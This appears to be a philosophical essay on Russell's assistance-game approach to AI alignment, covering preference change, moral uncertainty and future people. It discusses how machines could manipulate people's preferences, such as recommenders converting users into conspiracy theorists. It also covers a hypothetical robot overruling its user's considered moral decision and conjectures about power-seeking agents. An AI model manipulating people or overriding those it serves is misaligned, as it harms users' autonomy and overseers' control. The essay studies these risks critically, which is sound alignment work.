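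Someone who counts only informed preferences, as Harsanyi did, would first want to correct Harriet's mistakes. But people can be informed about pain either by a description or by experience. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, whereas patients who had been through both procedures would generally choose to repeat the longer one. Here experience leads people astray, although we usually think it is better than a description. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward answer to which preference should have authority.

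In the cold-water case, the robot could combine the two kinds of information by reminding Harriet that the long trial includes all of the short one plus another 30 seconds of pain, and then asking her again. This fits Russell's suggestion that a tactful robot could alert Harriet when she may be wrong about her own preferences. Many people would probably switch to the short trial. If Harriet still wanted the long one, it would be much harder to call her choice a mistake, and the robot should probably let her have it.

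Telling people the truth may have a bigger downside in a hospital. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, points out that the longer procedure might stop improving patients' memories once they know why the doctor is prolonging it. He still thinks prolonging it without telling them would be unacceptably paternalistic, because extra pain with no immediate medical benefit would matter to most patients. A robot nurse would face the same choice between asking for consent, which might lose the benefit, and deciding for the patient how much pain a better memory is worth.

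## What should a machine do when preferences change?

Kahneman's experiencing and remembering selves disagree about 90 seconds with a hand in cold water. Preferences also change over years, and someone at forty may want a very different life from the one she wanted at twenty. Russell distinguishes a *preference update*, in which a person learns more about preferences she already has, from a *preference change*, in which the preferences themselves become different for some reason other than new evidence about them.

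### Durian and the Sirens

Russell is uncertain whether he would like durian, and he may update as he learns more. He thinks there is already a fact about whether he would like it, which he could discover by tasting some or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it. A robot might even learn Harriet's taste before she does, if it detected that she has a strong genetic tendency to despise the flavor. This is no special problem for the program, because assistance games can allow for a human who is still learning her own preferences.

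In legend, Ulysses planned for a change in his own preferences. The Sirens' song drew sailors onto the rocks, and he wanted to hear it and survive. He told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. The song gave him a new desire, much as a drug or brain surgery might, rather than revealing what he had wanted all along.

Russell finds two problems with changing preferences. The first is whether a decision should follow the preferences a person has when she makes it or those she will have during and after its results. The second is why anyone would choose to change her preferences. Suppose Harriet prefers A to B, but an experience would make her prefer B to A. She would then choose B, which she doesn't now want, so she seems to have a reason to avoid the experience.

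Yet people do seek out such experiences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. Russell might reply that Giang already has the preference he is asking for. Russell argues similarly that a woman who wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and needs help acting on that preference. This seems right about the cake but less convincing about Giang, because he could joke now and prefers to spend his time on other things.

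### A patient who changes her mind

Ulysses is a fairly easy case because the spell wears off. Before and after the song, he agrees that the crew should ignore his orders during it. Cases where the new preferences last are harder.

Russell's example is medical care near the end of life, where people's preferences often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. Suppose Harriet is healthy at fifty and signs an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide for herself. In it she refuses a ventilator because she thinks life on one wouldn't be worth living. At sixty, she has a disease that is paralyzing her but has left her mind clear, and she asks for the ventilator.

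Doctors would normally follow her present wish, since such a directive applies only when the patient can't decide. A robot nurse should presumably do the same. But Ulysses's crew followed his earlier order instead, so we need to explain the difference. Perhaps Harriet has learned that life with the illness is better than she had imagined, in which case she was wrong at fifty about her own preferences. Or perhaps she used to care most about independence and now cares most about seeing her grandchildren. Then she made no mistake at fifty, and her younger self might be appalled. Both explanations fit the same behavior, so a machine would need a model of why people change their minds to tell which is right.

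Following the patient's present wish avoids this question only while the patient can form a considered wish. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy with her novels and painting. Suppose that before her illness she had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening disease once she had dementia, and she now gets pneumonia. Dworkin argued that respecting her autonomy means honoring the request, because she made it when she could still judge what would make her life as a whole good. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this could mean letting a contented patient die because of values she no longer holds.

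Russell's statements support both following Margo's earlier preferences and following her present ones. He defines a preference as a ranking of whole lives, which the earlier Margo had and the present Margo may be unable to form. But he also says that machines should implement people's current preferences, and the present Margo seems to like being alive.

### Averaging over a lifetime

Pettigrew took up this question while deciding whether to adopt a child. He thought parenthood might lead him to value time with friends less than time with the child, and he didn't know which values should guide his decision. He proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and decide using her current probabilities and a weighted average of all these selves' utilities.

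One of his cases is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But the training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Suppose also that she dreamed of joining the police as a girl. The utilities might look like this, with the last column showing how she would rate each job after taking it:

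| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 9 | 3 | 9 |

If her past self gets 20 percent of the weight and her present and future selves get 40 percent each, conservation scores 7.2 and police work 6.6. If the weights are 10, 20 and 70 percent, conservation scores 7.6 and police work 7.8. The second result assumes her values are certain to change. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they won't and she will go on rating police work at 3, its expected score falls to about 7.0 and she should choose conservation.

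The weights are difficult to choose. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band but now cares only about physics, and many people would say her abandoned dream has no claim on her. Pettigrew considers whether people owe something to past selves whose sacrifices benefited them. The weights may also change over time, so that a person pays to make a binding plan and later pays to escape it. Pettigrew replies that a person can be open to this kind of exploitation without being irrational.

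The average also requires a common scale for Aneri at twenty and Aneri at forty, which brings back the problem of comparing Alice's utility with Bob's. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are so transformative that a person can't know beforehand how she will value the result. A machine with data on thousands of parents might estimate this well. But Paul worries that a person who relies on such data isn't choosing authentically, and this worry seems stronger if a machine makes the choice for her.

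A further problem arises if the machine can affect Aneri's values. With the first set of weights, conservation wins by 0.6. If police training were redesigned so that she came to rate the job at 11, the police would win by 0.2, although neither her past nor her present self had changed its view. A machine that maximized the average would therefore have a reason to look for more effective ways of changing her.

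### Do feeds change people to get more clicks?

Any machine whose reward depends on satisfied preferences can gain by serving people better or by making their preferences easier to satisfy. Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that social media feeds already change people in this way. An algorithm that maximizes clicks could show people what they like, but it does better by changing them so that their clicks become more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is more cautious, and says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

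There is good evidence that feeds influence people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw and found small shifts in the emotions those users expressed. It also cites an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being.

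The evidence on ranking algorithms is more mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on how polarized they were. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content.

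*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behavior, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The algorithm may have changed users' tastes or discovered tastes they already had. The second interpretation fits the paper's suggestion to use such campaigns to find hidden preferences.

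None of these experiments tests Russell's specific mechanism, in which an algorithm drives people to extremes because extreme people are easier to predict. His argument shows that a system planning far enough ahead would have an incentive to do this if it could. A simpler system that only predicts the next click might still change people, but not as a strategy for making them easier to predict.

Users may also be able to protect themselves, but only if they notice a feed's influence on them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which such users can limit the shift in their opinions by gradually consuming less, while still getting some benefit from the platform.

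### Preferences about how to change

Russell considers it impossible to bar machines from affecting people's preferences, since any useful robot will probably have some effect on them. Someone with a robot cook, for instance, may lose interest in cooking.

Russell suggests instead that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. A person might think she would end up with better preferences after traveling, debating moral traditions or spending time alone to think. Russell calls such a process *preference-neutral* if she doesn't expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction. As with an experiment, she can't predict the result, but she expects to be glad of it. Neutrality alone doesn't make a process acceptable, because a blow to the head could also have unpredictable effects.

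Meta-preferences can change too. A recruit who would once have hated a cult's methods may approve of them after a year inside. Pettigrew discusses a similar objection that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raise against judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards. People may approve only because the nudge changed their values. A machine could instead ask people whether they approve of a change before it happens, but then someone raised in a closed community might never agree to travel or debate.

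Whether a process is neutral also depends on who is predicting its effects. Harriet may not know what a year abroad would do to her politics, but a machine that has followed a million travelers may be able to predict it well, and could steer her by recommending Copenhagen instead of Dubai. Few processes will be neutral for a machine that predicts people well, even if they feel neutral to the person. Russell could require the machine to ignore its predictions or to tell Harriet about them, but he would then need a rule about honest influence as well as a list of acceptable processes.

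His most convincing suggestion is a more modest one, software that points out the long-term consequences of people's decisions and teaches people to recognize those consequences themselves. This mainly helps people act on preferences they already have, so it raises fewer of these difficulties.

### Eight definitions of success

Russell later worked on the problem with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They introduced a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has these parts:

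- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of actions for the machine, A
- a set Θ of possible states of mind, where each θ has its own reward function R_θ
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind

In a basic assistance game, θ is hidden but fixed. Here θ can change, including as a result of the machine's actions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every reward function and how people move between them, so any remaining difficulty is not due to ignorance. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have.

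In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now never wants to see any, and values the first exposure at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100. Over three steps the total would be −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a machine that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles how recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work.

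They compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

| What the machine aims at | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| *Real-time reward*: judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | Converts Bob |
| *Final reward*: judge everything by the person's last preferences | Converts Bob even faster, since his first objection no longer counts |
| *Initial reward*: judge everything by the person's first preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
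| *Natural shifts reward*: use the preferences the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| *Constrained real-time reward*: use real-time reward, but leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often permits little or nothing |
| *Myopic reward*: consider only the next step | Makes the machine less capable, and still allows clickbait |
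| *Privileged reward*: use one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| *ParetoUD*: do at least as well as inaction by every reward function, and choose an efficient policy among those that do | May permit only inaction |

Initial reward can still give a machine a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would lose 10 units per step as measured by his new preferences.

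Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short-sighted recommender will use clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. A longer horizon corrects this, but also gives the machine time to profit from converting Bob.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, would allow much ordinary help. For example, a student might prefer having a tutor to having none, both before and after the tutor teaches her to love mathematics. But the rule blocks an action if the person would object to it in any state of mind they could reach, including those that only manipulation would produce. In Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone. That is right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe an addict who refuses treatment and would later be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that a different story with the same mathematics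 can make the influence seem desirable. So the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their results also don't fully test Russell's remedy, because their reward functions can't directly express meta-preferences, which are preferences about moving from one state of mind to another.

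### Telling change from noise, and setting limits

A machine also has to decide whether a preference has really changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, repeating six of the cases across sessions held over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer factors, while others varied more randomly. A machine should presumably follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues found that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone.

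Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and try to limit how. They find ParetoUD too conservative. In their proposal, a system maximizes its estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not regret the outcome when she looks back.
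- *Bounded influence*: it should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint adds a ban on changing people by deceiving them, whatever they say afterwards. The second has the same weakness as final reward, since a thoroughly manipulated person may regret nothing. Bounded influence is meant to prevent such manipulation. At each moment, the designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under some baseline, then limits both that distance and its sum over time. But a small, lasting change keeps adding to the sum. A shift of 0.1 units uses up 10 units of the allowance in 100 days, even if the person has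 simply learned to love opera. Kanwal and Tran would let designers choose a suitable baseline, such as a human tutor for an AI tutor, which reduces the problem.

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints meta-preferences, but designers would set them, whereas Russell wanted machines to learn meta-preferences from each person. Their target also includes objective aspects of human flourishing, which departs from Russell's first principle. They acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for people whose existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

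The preferences of whole societies change too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this research from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and social networks. Russell wants machines to follow the preferences of people alive at the time, and compares permanently building in the preferences of 2019 to writing a constitution that nobody can amend. He thinks people in 2099 should be able to override those preferences if they decide to on reflection, because they will have to live with the results. But by then machines may have been influencing what people want for eighty years, in which case an assistant that defers to the people of 2099 would partly defer to the effects of earlier machines.

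## Is uncertainty about preferences the same as moral uncertainty?

A machine could track what people want through every change in their preferences and still do the wrong thing, if what people want is not the right standard. Moral uncertainty is doubt about the standard itself. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may have every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* points out that complete information about the world would not remove this kind of uncertainty.

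Russell's machine is unsure what people want, but it is certain that its task is to give them what they want. A morally uncertain machine would also doubt whether that is the right task.

The two are easy to confuse, partly because AI researchers call both "moral uncertainty". Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, applies the term to any agent with an uncertain utility function. In his example, an agent values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't, so it has a reason to study history. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a reader's response to Russell's book, uses the term for Russell's scheme.

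The mathematics can also be the same, since a machine uncertain about preferences and a machine uncertain about morality may both maximize expected utility across several candidate utility functions. Russell reports the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that moral philosophers neglected uncertainty about moral value until very recently, much as AI researchers neglected uncertainty about objectives. The two machines differ in which candidates the designer includes and what they treat as evidence. In an assistance game, every candidate describes what the human might want.

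### A promise to a dead novelist

Suppose Harriet promised a dying novelist that she would burn his last manuscript, but never did. Her robot could now publish it. Publication would give living people a net gain of 10 units of preference satisfaction, after accounting for the discomfort of those who dislike broken promises. The robot assigns 80 percent probability to a theory on which nobody owes anything to the dead, and 20 percent to a theory on which breaking this promise is a wrong of 100.

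A robot that serves living people's preferences publishes the book, because 10 is more than 0. A morally uncertain robot also takes into account that publishing might be wrong. Publishing is worth 10 on the more likely theory and 10 − 100 = −90 on the stricter one, for an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. This robot therefore keeps the promise. It would publish only if it thought the stricter theory was less than 10 percent likely.

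By watching living people's choices, the robot might learn that the gain is 12 rather than 10, or that fewer people care about promises than it had thought, but it would not learn whether anyone owes the novelist anything. If everyone alive stopped caring about promises to the dead, the preference-serving robot would have no reason to keep this one, while the morally uncertain robot could still think it 20 percent likely that publishing is a serious wrong.

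### How to choose between moral theories

The morally uncertain robot *maximized expected choiceworthiness*, a method that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a moral theory. The method works like maximizing expected utility, but the agent averages over moral theories.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes decisions depend on how we count theories. In their example, Sophie could kill one person to save ten. She is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids the killing, so by this rule she should kill. She then realizes that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she is 30 percent confident in each. The theory that forbids the killing is now the one she finds most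 likely, so by the same rule she should refrain, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favor killing.

Someone who is morally uncertain could choose whichever option is most likely to be right, but this rule ignores how wrong an option might be. For example, Susan has medicine for a human patient and a chimpanzee, and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal or not at all. Giving all the medicine to one patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Dividing it is slightly wrong on both views, so it has no chance of being right, but it seems the wisest choice because it avoids any risk of a grave wrong.

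These are good arguments for considering the stakes, but doing so requires comparing them across theories, and moral theories, like two people's utility scales, have no shared unit. If the broken promise were a wrong of 40 instead of 100, publishing would have an expected value of 10 − 8 = 2, and the robot would publish. A theory with very large numbers can also dominate the others. If breaking the promise were a wrong of a million, the robot would have to keep it unless it gave the stricter theory a probability below one in 100,000.

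MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons between theories are natural. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count presumably put the same value on saving a human life. The robot might be able to compare its two theories in a similar way if both treat breaking a serious promise to a living person as a wrong of 100 and differ only about promises to the dead. This wouldn't help with a theory on which no amount of preference satisfaction can justify breaking a promise.

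For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance voting*, in which the agent rescales each theory's numbers so that they are equally spread out. This gives each theory equal influence before the agent weights the theories by their probabilities. The table shows what various rules imply for the manuscript, including variance voting applied to these two options alone.

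| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serve living people's preferences | Gain of 10 | Publish |
| Follow the likeliest theory | 80 percent against 20 percent | Publish |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness, with a wrong of 100 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Keep the promise |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness, with a wrong of 40 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Publish |
| Variance voting | Equal stakes, so 80 percent outweighs 20 percent | Publish |
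| Avoid the worst possible result | Publishing risks −90, keeping the promise only forgoes 10 | Keep the promise |

Another approach is to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. In a single vote, the 80 delegates who think nobody owes anything to the dead would defeat the 20 who disagree. But delegates can bargain. The 20 might offer their votes on other matters in return for keeping this promise, and the 80 might accept because they would lose only 10 units. Delegates of a less likely theory could then protect what matters most to them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects that such a parliament still has to set an exchange rate between theories. This seems right, since somebody has to set the voting rules and how much each side would give up, and the outcome depends on both.

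*MET* (2026) prompts a language model to choose a rule from a menu that includes reasoning within one theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. As the table shows, these rules can give different answers for the same probabilities, so choosing among them is partly a moral decision. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) warns against drawing practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories.

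### Russell's doubts

Russell discusses moral uncertainty in one paragraph of *Human Compatible* and gives two reasons to doubt the idea. One is that it may not make sense to assign probabilities to moral theories as we do to tomorrow's weather. He asks how likely it is that Thanos is exactly right. Thanos is a film villain who believes that if half of all people disappeared, the rest would be more than twice as happy.

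Most people would probably answer "very unlikely", which suggests that the question makes some sense. MacAskill and colleagues consider a related objection, that moral truths are necessary and so have no chance of being otherwise. They point out that mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

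The example shows that we can sensibly be uncertain about necessary truths, but it doesn't fully answer Russell. The ten digits occur about equally often in π, so we have a reason to give each a probability of one in ten, and we can check the answer. Nobody has a comparable reason to give the stricter theory of promises a probability of 20 percent rather than 5 percent, even though the robot would decide differently above and below 10 percent.

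Russell's other reason is that moral theories recommend such different things. He thinks people must work out which theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they make momentous decisions or entrust them to machines. This is good advice when people can wait, and a morally uncertain agent would often agree, since more thought might prevent a terrible mistake.

But some decisions can't wait. A government considering a carbon tax has to weigh people alive now against people in the future, and not taxing carbon is also a decision. Eckersley notes that software that helps allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs between length of life, quality of life and fertility, whether or not its designers stated them. Also, to find a theory without unacceptable consequences, we would first need to agree on which consequences are unacceptable.

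Russell could reply that his program avoids the problem because its first principle specifies a tool's purpose and is not a moral theory. People would do the moral thinking, and the machine would learn the results. If Harriet were unsure about her promise and wanted to err on the side of keeping it, her robot would take that into account.

This is a reasonable division of labor, but it doesn't make the program morally neutral. If living people would, on balance, prefer to have the book, the first principle requires the robot to publish it. So the program assumes an answer to the moral question, at least for machines. A designer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this answer is seriously wrong takes a moral risk by building such a robot, even if the robot has no uncertainty about it.

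### What if no complete ranking is acceptable?

Russell hopes for a theory that avoids unacceptable consequences, but there may not be one. Philosophers, mostly in population ethics, have found principles that each seem compelling but cannot all be satisfied. One principle might require that B is better than A, another that C is better than B, and a third that A is better than C. Any complete ranking of A, B and C must violate at least one of these principles.

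Eckersley argues that machines making high-stakes decisions should respond to such results with uncertainty, because people disagree too much for a designer to pick which principle to give up. He also proves that if the machine's ranking may leave pairs of outcomes unranked, it must leave at least two unranked in each such cycle. If it left only one, the other comparisons would together imply a ranking for that pair.

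Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1. With *n* principles, at least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more (25 percent if there are four principles).

Eckersley adds that learning from people, as in an assistance game, doesn't solve the problem, because people's own judgments about pairs of outcomes contain the same conflicts. This is a difficulty for Russell, whose machine starts with uncertainty of roughly the right kind but treats it as something that more evidence should reduce. If people firmly hold all the conflicting principles, a machine that became nearly certain of one utility function would have made a mistake. But some philosophers think we should accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. If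 they are right, the remaining principles may be consistent, and the theorem no longer requires any uncertainty.

A related objection is that Russell's machine is uncertain about too little. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether the person has one. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of uncertainty, because every possibility it considers is a utility function. If the woman choosing between law and music really can't rank them, the machine may shift its probabilities between functions that slightly favor law and functions that slightly favor music, but it will never conclude that she has no ranking.

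Spizzirri is right about the standard model, but he too quickly assumes that the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's case for incommensurable values shows that people lack utility functions. A designer could also include possibilities in which people's preferences have gaps, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. Spizzirri would probably answer that this wider set of possibilities is still fixed in advance. He wants systems that can revise the concepts they use to understand values, and he leaves open whether anyone can build them. Even a machine that allowed for gaps in people's preferences could remain certain that its task was to serve those preferences, in which case it would still publish the manuscript.

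### Machines that weigh moral theories

Some researchers are designing machines that use several moral theories. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026), for instance, gives separate weights to consequentialism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics.

Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that such weights should depend on the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. The insulin could save many lives if the blockade continues, but the robot has little time to predict whether it will. They therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

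This can lead the robot to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose two theories start with equal weight. Under utilitarianism, the insulin scores 10 and the patient 8, and under a rule-based theory, they score 2 and 1. If the robot cuts utilitarianism's weight for the insulin to a tenth of its starting value and rescales the weights to add up to 1, the insulin scores about 2.7 overall and the patient 4.5, so the robot saves the patient.

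Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can have this effect. They regard it as a sign that context matters rather than as a defect, but it seems more like a reason to keep moral and factual uncertainty apart. If a utilitarian distrusts her forecast, she should lower her estimate of the lives the insulin will save and leave her confidence in utilitarianism unchanged.

Their probabilities also stand for the share of people who endorse each theory. If a fifth of the public believed that promises to the dead are binding, a robot designed this way could use the same 20 percent as before. But a survey could then settle the matter, and if nobody held the belief any longer, the robot would ignore it. This may be a fair way to represent public disagreement, but the robot would still be relying on people's opinions without checking whether they are correct.

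### Who should have the last word?

A machine with moral uncertainty of its own may be harder to correct. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose true utility function depends on a coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the agent can never learn how the coin landed, it averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had one fixed utility function, as the pizza-ordering robot did when it couldn't ask its guest. Similarly, if nothing counts as evidence about which theory of promises is true, the morally uncertain robot will act as if it were certain that breaking this promise carries a penalty of 20. Under the off-switch theorem, a machine has a reason to defer only if people's answers can improve its decisions, and Harriet's answer could not improve the robot's decision about the promise.

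A designer could have the robot treat people's moral judgments as evidence. Ord observes that moral uncertainty leads people to ask each other for moral advice. Suppose Harriet thinks it over and tells the robot that the promise no longer binds her.

- If the robot believes that people get such questions right 80 percent of the time, its probability for the stricter theory falls from 20 percent to about 6. Publishing is then worth about 4, so it publishes.
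- If it believes they get them right only 60 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 14 percent. Publishing is worth about −4, so the robot overrules her.

The robot's decision changes when the reliability it assigns to people's moral judgments crosses about 69 percent. It can't learn how reliable those judgments are, because it has no correct answers to compare them with. A designer would have to choose a value, and could make the robot too stubborn or too easily persuaded.

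The preference-serving robot has the opposite weakness. It takes Harriet's considered answer as evidence of what she wants and has no separate moral reason to resist her. But it can't notice that satisfying preferences is the wrong standard, because that isn't among the possibilities it considers. If people are making a moral error, the robot will help them make it until they notice it themselves.

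Eckersley suspects that moral certainty is the greater danger. He conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to take power from others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to others who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares the certain agents to totalitarian movements. The conjectures are plausible but unproved. Yudkowsky's coin example suggests that uncertainty alone is not enough, because an agent that averages over its doubts can act like one that has none. An agent with gaps in its ranking might be safer, because it could ask for human supervision where it has no answer.

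Designers could also let a machine use moral uncertainty to decide when to speak up, but not when to overrule people. Harriet's robot would remind her of the promise, explain why breaking it might be a serious wrong, and publish only if she still wanted it to. This gives up some protection, since she may ignore a correct warning. But as long as nobody can check a machine's probabilities for moral theories, this seems safer than letting the machine act on them against her considered decision.

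## What happens to future people, animals and others who cannot express preferences?

A machine's decisions may affect a newborn baby, a hen and a person who will be born in 2150, but none of them can think over a question and give the machine an answer, the way Harriet can tell her robot about her promise to the novelist.

Russell's first principle covers only human preferences. He means this literally, saying that the machine should be beneficial to humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches". A preference, in his sense, must also rank whole future lives and affect some actual or hypothetical choice. The groups discussed in this section fail different parts of this test.

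| | Human? | Makes choices a machine could observe? | Could rank whole lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not yet born | Yes | Not yet | Later, if they are born |
| Infants | Yes | A few | Later |
| Adults with very severe lifelong cognitive disabilities | Yes | Some | No |
| Hens, pigs and many other animals | No | Many | Probably not |

Animals make plenty of choices, so it is mainly the word "human" that leaves them out.

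### People who will exist anyway

Russell starts by giving everyone's preferences equal weight, and says that perhaps the most important caveat concerns the possibly vast number of people not yet born. Some of their preferences are easy to predict. People in Lagos in 2150 will want clean water, and a machine can predict this in much the same way that it predicts what a living stranger wants.

The number of future people causes more trouble. Suppose a policy takes 100 units of utility from each of 8 billion living people and gives 1 unit to each of 8 trillion future people. With equal weights, the total gain is ten times the total loss, so the machine should adopt the policy. This is like the Somalia problem, except that the people who need the robot's help live in the future. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction, notes that civilization might last for billions of years, which makes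 preventing its destruction one of the principal moral issues if we add up everyone's well-being.

### When a choice decides who will exist

Preferences give less guidance when the machine's decision affects who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the modern debate to Derek Parfit's work on such cases. One case involves two women. The first is pregnant and has an illness that will disable her child unless she takes a simple treatment, so she harms that child if she refuses it. The second is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disability, but if she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child.

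Most people think the second woman should wait. But if she doesn't, her child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child. If he is glad to be alive, a machine that looks for frustrated preferences will find none in him.

Large policies have the same effect. A decision to use up natural resources changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. After a century or two, the population might consist entirely of people who would not have existed under a policy of conservation. They may be poorer than the people who would have lived under that policy, and still be glad that nobody chose conservation.

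### The Repugnant Conclusion

A designer could compare populations by their total utility or by their average. When the number of people is fixed, these rules always agree, so the difference didn't matter for Alice and Bob. It matters here:

| | World A | World Z |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Utility of each life | 100 | 1.1 |
| Total | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion |
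| Average | 100 | 1.1 |

If 0 marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, but the total view still ranks Z higher. The view implies that for any large population of very happy people, some much bigger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

We can reach the same result without assuming that totals are what matter:

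1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101, and add 10 billion other people at 50. The original people gain and the newcomers have good lives, so this seems to be an improvement.
3. Now put all 20 billion at 80. The average rises from 75.5 to 80 and the inequality disappears, so this seems to be another improvement.

If both steps are improvements, a population of 20 billion at utility 80 is better than one of 10 billion at utility 100. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's utility by a fifth. After twenty rounds, there are about 10 quadrillion people at utility 1.15.

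The average view blocks the argument at the second step, because the average falls from 100 to 75.5. But it also has the ugly implication that adding people who suffer at −90 to a world where everyone suffers at −100 would be an improvement, because it would raise the average. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, surveys other responses, such as giving each additional person less weight or denying that "better than" is transitive. It finds that these theories often avoid Parfit's conclusion but have other counterintuitive ones.

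### Does creating satisfied preferences do any good?

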